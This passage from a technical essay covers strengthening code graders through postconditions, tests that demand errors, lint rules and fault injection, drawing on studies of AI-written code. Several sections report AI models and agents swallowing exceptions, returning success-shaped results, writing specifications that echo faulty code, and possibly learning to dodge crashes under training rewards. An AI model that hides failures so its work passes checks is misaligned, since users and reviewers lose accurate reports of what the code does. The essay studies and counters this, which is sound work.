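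Moving from silver to gold takes less work than it seems to. According to AdaCore, reaching silver requires precise types, simple preconditions and postconditions, and sometimes loop invariants, and the first pass can be a lot of work. Developers who have reached silver therefore know how to write conditions and have a verifier running. A team adding a postcondition to an existing Kani harness is in much the same position.

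### Who writes the postcondition

A full specification can be nearly as long as the program. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, collected 1,006 competition problems with Rust code, specifications and proofs. The median specification has 26 lines, compared with 33 for the code and 94 for the proof. Some tasks are easier. The sum of the numbers from 1 to n has a complete postcondition in one line:

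```rust
ensures result == n * (n + 1) / 2
```

Once a specification exists, a model can write much of the proof at low cost. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cost of $0.04 per task for a system that writes and repairs Verus proofs. A property-based test needs no proof. Adding a minimal postcondition therefore mainly requires someone to spend time deciding what must be true of the answer.

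Models are less reliable at writing specifications than at writing code. In tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote correct Rust for 97.5% of the problems but a correct specification for only 57.2%. The next best model at specifications, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 27.2%. Each model had a single attempt and had to match the whole trusted specification. Writing one or two true and useful lines is easier, but the benchmark doesn't measure it.

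A greater danger is that the model describes what faulty code does rather than what the task requires. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 wrong C programs and task descriptions, without saying that the programs were wrong. The models wrote specifications, and the verifier Frama-C checked the programs against them. Only about a quarter of the programs got a specification that matched the task.

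In 185 of the 2,709 attempts (6.8%), Frama-C accepted the wrong program. In 74 of these cases the specification was too weak to reveal the mistake, and in 111 it repeated the mistake. For correct programs, the models produced a specification that Frama-C could prove in only 18.5% of attempts. At these rates, if half of all submitted programs were wrong, more than a quarter of the accepted ones would be wrong.

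Asking the models to work out the conditions from the description before they saw the code made almost no difference by itself. Hiding the code completely makes proofs harder, because a verifier needs loop invariants that fit the particular program. When the models saw only the description and the function's signature, Frama-C could prove just 9.3% of the specifications for correct programs. Property-based tests need only the precondition and the postcondition. A model can write both from the description before any code exists, so mistakes in the code can't influence them.

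A person should still read the postconditions. For `total`, that means checking whether each of the two rules is true of every correct program. A postcondition that is too strict rejects good code, and the person who knows the task is best placed to notice.

### Running a postcondition on wrong answers

People often fail to notice what a postcondition leaves out, but a computer can look for gaps if the postcondition is executable. A grader can run it on an input together with an answer known to be wrong, and if it returns true, it is too weak. The weak version of `MaxCorrect` fails this test because its condition, `result >= 0`, returns true for the list `5`, `3`, `7` and the wrong maximum 0. The grader can also run the postcondition on correct answers, and if it returns false for any of them, it is too strict.

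Xie and colleagues built a tool called Post2Exe that turns Verus postconditions into ordinary Rust programs for this purpose. They collected wrong answers in three ways:

1. An AI model wrote five plausible but faulty versions of each program, and the researchers kept those that passed some of the tests but not all.
2. The tool cargo-mutants made small changes to the correct program.
3. A script altered correct answers directly until there were enough wrong ones.

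The median problem ended up with 2,610 wrong answers. The method found 60 incomplete postconditions among the 1,006 problems, even though people had already reviewed every specification. In one of these problems, the function should return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is missing. The postcondition accepted −9 and −8 because it didn't require each position to be −1 or at least 0. The researchers then added that range condition. A range condition that is useless by itself can therefore still close a gap in a much stronger specification.

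Post2Exe can convert only 85% of the postconditions. The rest include conditions on infinitely many values, which no program can check one by one, so people have to review them. The quality of the wrong answers also matters, because a postcondition that rejects every absurd answer may still accept one that is wrong by 1.

This method doesn't work directly for the joining rule, which compares the results of three runs and so can't be applied to a single answer. The equivalent is to run the rule on whole programs known to be wrong, such as the stub, the line counter and `largest`. The first two pass, so the rule's author knows it needs another line.

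## Catching swallowed errors

The error-swallowing version of `total` passes every test and every comparison with a reference as long as the texts are all well-formed. On the lines `3`, `x` and `4`, it counts the `x` as 0 and returns `Ok(7)`, although the description requires an error.

Some graders leave out malformed inputs on purpose. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes EvalPlus, a method for strengthening coding benchmarks. EvalPlus adds preconditions to tasks and discards generated inputs that violate them, because a program's behaviour on such inputs may be undefined and grading it would be unfair. But Lim, Hahn and colleagues point out in *ContractEval* that task descriptions often leave preconditions implicit. A program can then score highly without rejecting inputs it should reject.

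The tests people write also concentrate on ordinary behaviour. Hora and Fraser (*Exceptional Behaviors*, 2026) ran the test suites of 25 Python systems and recorded every exception. Among the methods that raised exceptions, the median method did so in 1 call out of 10. The tests for Python's calendar library called one function 221 times, only three of them with an invalid month.

### What swallowed errors do in human-written systems

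*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) studied 198 serious failures in five widely used systems that store or process data on many machines. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost access or data. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. In 25% of the catastrophic failures, it ignored the error or only logged it.

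One of these failures destroyed data in HBase, a distributed database. When part of a table grew too large, HBase deleted the record of that part and then split the part in two. If the split failed, the error handler only wrote a log message. The old part was then gone from the records, and the new parts didn't exist. The developers fixed this by having HBase retry the split.

These shares cover only the worst failures of five systems. Bad error handling contributed to only 25% of the less severe failures, and the study could not count errors that the software handled well. Stopping can also be the wrong response. In another 8% of the catastrophic failures, a handler meant for one fatal problem caught other exceptions too and shut everything down. A brief fault in one central server of the HDFS file system brought down the whole cluster this way.

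### Lint rules for exception handlers

A *lint rule* flags a suspicious pattern in source code without running the code. One common rule flags empty exception handlers, and another flags handlers that catch almost everything, such as Python's `except Exception`. Both rules work without information about the task.

Yuan and colleagues built a checker called Aspirator that looks for three patterns in Java programs: an error handler that is empty or only writes to a log, a broad handler that shuts the program down, and a handler with "TODO" or "FIXME" in its comments. It checked each system in less than 15 seconds on a laptop. In nine systems, it found 121 bugs and 379 doubtful practices. Another 115 warnings, 19% of the total, were false alarms. Most of these systems already used other bug-finding tools. The researchers reported 171 of the findings, and developers confirmed or fixed 143. Fixing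 what Aspirator flags would have prevented a third of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems of the original study.

Aspirator skips some error handlers to avoid flagging intended fallbacks. It accepts an empty handler if the protected code sets a variable and the next lines check it, because those lines handle the error. The researchers also set it to ignore missing files and errors during shutdown. These settings removed many false alarms, but a missing file can matter, for instance if it holds the price list.

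Some exception handlers look like they swallow errors but are correct. The web framework Flask has a function that tests whether one path is inside another. It tries an operation that raises a `ValueError` if the path is not inside, catches the exception and returns `False`. When Hora and Fraser ran Flask's tests, 441 of 448 calls to this function raised the exception.

A swallowed error can also get past both common rules. This is the loop of `total` in Python:

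```python
for line in text.splitlines():
    try:
        n = int(line)
    except ValueError:
        n = 0
    result += n
```

The handler contains code and catches only one kind of exception, yet the result for `3`, `x` and `4` is still 7. A rule against returning or assigning a default in a handler would flag this code, but it would also flag Flask's function.

Lint rules do find a lot in AI-written code. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran lint tools on about 302,600 public code changes that carried the mark of an AI assistant. Broad exception handling was the most common finding, with 41,374 cases, or 14.9% of all findings in Python. In one case, Claude Code put `except: pass` around code that loads metadata in the web archiving tool ArchiveBox, and somebody fixed it within hours.

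The number of swallowed errors is probably lower than 41,374, because a broad handler may still report the error properly. When two of the researchers checked 99 findings of all kinds, about 86% were real issues. The study included no human-written code, so it can't show whether models write more of these handlers than people do.

### Comparing AI-written and human-written files

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, wrote a scanner that looks for code likely to hide failures, such as handlers that swallow exceptions or functions that return a success after a critical step has failed. He ran it on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 attributed to people. The AI files averaged 0.435 serious findings each and the human files 0.242, a ratio of 1.8. The AI files had the higher average in all three languages.

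| Language | Files per group | AI, serious findings per file | Human, serious findings per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 327 | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| Python | 311 | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| TypeScript | 317 | 0.319 | 0.224 |

Parris took the AI files from AIDev, a collection of changes that coding agents submitted to public projects, and the human files from GitHub changes with no sign of AI use. He took at most four human files from any one project and matched the two groups by language and file size, but not by what the software does. If agents more often write code that calls web services, for example, their files would contain more error handling and so more chances for a finding.

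The result also depends on one author's judgement of what counts as serious, which he built into his scanner. Parris acknowledges that some of the patterns it flags are intentional. Averages like these can also depend on a few files. In his earlier pilot, one file accounted for 22 of the 32 serious findings in human-written TypeScript.

Exception handling showed the largest gap, with 263 failures in AI files and 185 in human ones. AI and human files did about equally well on several other checks, and human files did worse on unsupervised background tasks, so the scanner doesn't seem to flag AI code more in general. The study is reasonable evidence that AI-attributed files contain more suspicious exception handling, but weaker evidence of how much more.

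Parris proposes a cause, which he calls the *Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis*. People who rate a model's code during training penalise crashes heavily but may not notice a wrong or incomplete result, so training on their ratings would favour code that catches every exception and returns something. A grader based on the three generic checks creates the same incentive. The file comparison can't test this hypothesis, because it measures finished code and not the effect of training. Parris lists comparing models before and after training on human feedback as future work.

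Model developers treat the pattern as a real problem, whatever its cause. OpenAI's published coding instructions for its Codex models forbid broad handlers, silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks". They also forbid returning early on invalid input without "logging/notification". But a log entry alone may not be enough, because the calling program usually doesn't read the log.

### Types and compiler warnings

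Some languages make it hard to overlook a failure by accident. In Rust, `line.parse::<u64>()` returns a `Result`, and the compiler rejects any attempt to add it to a sum before the program has extracted the number. If the program doesn't need a value from the `Result`, the compiler only warns. This function reads a text from a file or a network connection and passes it to `total`:

```rust
fn total_from(mut source: impl std::io::Read) -> Result<u64, &'static str> {
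    let mut text = String::new();
    let _ = source.read_to_string(&mut text);
    total(&text)
}
```

The `let _ =` on the third line suppresses the compiler's warning about an unused `Result`, which a grader could otherwise turn into an error. If the source fails on the first read, `text` stays empty and the function returns `Ok(0)`.

A default value passes the type check in the same way. The expression `line.parse::<u64>().unwrap_or(0)` is an ordinary number, so the compiler accepts it. The type system can require a program to handle a failure, but it can't check that the program handles it correctly.

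For many exceptions, Java's compiler requires the calling code to catch the exception or declare that it may pass it on. Yuan and colleagues think this is one reason why developers had noticed nearly all the errors behind the catastrophic failures, though they had handled them carelessly. In HBase, one empty handler contained the comment "Will never happen", but an integer overflow could have caused the exception, and ignoring it could have lost data. When the researchers ran Aspirator on its own code, they found five empty handlers that they had written only to make the program compile. An AI agent that keeps editing until its code compiles can take the same shortcut.

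Intended fallbacks cause little trouble here because one short expression, such as `let _ =` or `unwrap_or`, is enough to permit them. A stricter grader could ban these expressions, but it would reject correct defaults, such as a discount of 0 for an item with no discount. A milder option is to require a comment explaining each use. The comment doesn't prove that the reason is good, but it gives a reviewer a short list to read.

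### Tests that demand an error

The most direct way to catch the faulty `total` is to test it on a malformed text:

```rust
assert!(total("3\nx\n4").is_err());
assert_eq!(total("3\n4"), Ok(7));
```

The first line rejects the error-swallowing version, and the second rejects a program that returns an error for everything. The pair works best when the two texts differ only in the fault. Each kind of failure needs its own pair, because a program can handle one correctly and swallow another. In the table, M is the largest 64-bit number.

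| Must return an error | Must succeed | Wrong answer that the first text exposes |
|---|---|---|
| `3`, `x`, `4` | `3`, `4` gives 7 | 7, from counting `x` as 0 |
| `3`, a blank line, `4` | `3`, `0`, `4` gives 7 | 7, from skipping blank lines |
| `3`, `-1`, `4` | `3`, `1`, `4` gives 8 | 6, from accepting negative numbers |
| M, `1` | M, `0` gives M | 0, from wrapping on overflow |

These tests can miss any kind of failure that their author didn't think of. They also accept any error, including one with a misleading message. Checking the exact message would prevent that, but it would reject correct programs that use different wording.

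A false alarm occurs only if the task allows a fallback. The test author therefore has to decide what should happen on bad input, and the task description should include that decision.

Coding agents often leave their error handling untested. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) also used AIDev, studying changes by five agents. They ran each project's tests on the changes it had accepted and recorded which added lines the tests executed.

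| Added lines that no test ran | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Try-catch | 81.0% of 1,356 | 86.0% of 43 |
| Raising an exception | 82.3% of 536 | 67.5% of 80 |
| Method call | 73.6% of 4,516 | 36.7% of 403 |
| Assignment | 63.1% of 9,472 | 16.1% of 671 |

In Python, the tests covered error handling only somewhat less than the rest of the added code, because they missed most of that code too. The gap in Java is much larger, but it is based on just 43 try-catch lines. The study includes only projects that the researchers could build, and it doesn't compare the results with human changes. It also labels each line by its innermost construct, so an assignment inside a handler probably counts as an assignment. A test can also run a line without checking the result, so the share of error handling with a useful test could be even lower.

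A grader can use the same measurement to list the handlers that no test enters, then ask for a test of each. Yuan and colleagues found that such tests would have exposed another 23% of the catastrophic failures, beyond those with an obvious pattern like an empty handler. These handlers were so wrong that running them once in the right circumstances would have revealed the fault.

### Making a file read or network call fail

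A malformed text can't make a disk fail. *Fault injection* does this artificially, by replacing a call that normally works with one that returns an error. For `total_from`, a few lines of Rust are enough:

```rust
struct Broken;
impl std::io::Read for Broken {
    fn read(&mut self, _: &mut [u8]) -> std::io::Result<usize> {
        Err(std::io::Error::other("disk fault"))
    }
}
```

The test is then `assert!(total_from(Broken).is_err())`. The version with `let _ =` returns `Ok(0)` and fails. To pass, the function has to hand the error to its caller:

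```rust
source.read_to_string(&mut text).map_err(|_| "cannot read")?;
```

Demanding an error after every injected fault would be too strict, because a good program may retry the call or read a second copy of the file. A fairer rule uses the postcondition Q. For every valid input x and every call that can fail:

if that call fails, C reports an error to its caller, or Q(x, C(x)) still holds

Someone has to decide which results Q allows, for instance whether a web page may lack its decorative image. If Q excludes an intended fallback, the rule raises a false alarm.

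In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) applied fault injection to 9,100 programs that ten models wrote for 24 everyday server tasks, such as refunding an order. Their tool interrupts a program just before it changes a database or file or sends an email, either by making the call return an error that the program can catch or by stopping the whole program. The tool then reruns the program, as an operator would, and inspects the data.

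With ordinary prompts and the default database settings, 2,049 programs worked in normal conditions. Of these, 39% left the data half-updated after at least one interruption, for example by deleting an attached file but not the database record that points to it. The 39% is not a count of programs that swallowed errors. Only five programs got different verdicts when the interruption was a catchable error rather than a full stop, so the main problem was the order and grouping of the changes. The researchers also checked the data but not what the caller received, so a program that returned a success after a failed write could still pass if the data were consistent and the second run finished the job.

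A program's verdict can depend on settings outside its code. By default, Python's SQLite library groups changes and discards them if the program stops before confirming them. Many applications turn this off, so each change takes effect immediately. Of the database programs that never left data half-updated under the default setting, 54% did so with grouping turned off. A refund program that paid the customer once under the default paid twice when the researchers changed the setting and reran it after a crash. A grader should inject faults under each setting the program is likely to run under.

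Fault injection takes more preparation than the other additions. Mahmud and colleagues ran 202,401 scenarios, with up to 40 interruption points per program. They had to set the clock to a fixed time and give each run its own temporary folder, because some programs built "unique" names from the time and gave different results when run a second later. Before each round, they also checked the tool on 58 programs, some safe and some deliberately unsafe.

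Even thorough fault injection can miss errors that arise only in unusual circumstances. The developers of Hadoop, one of the five systems Yuan and colleagues studied, had their own fault injection tool, but it had missed the Hadoop failures in the study. Of the failures across all five systems, 77% required more than one event, such as writing a file and then adding a server, and the order usually mattered. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend starting from each error handler and working backwards to construct a test that reaches it.
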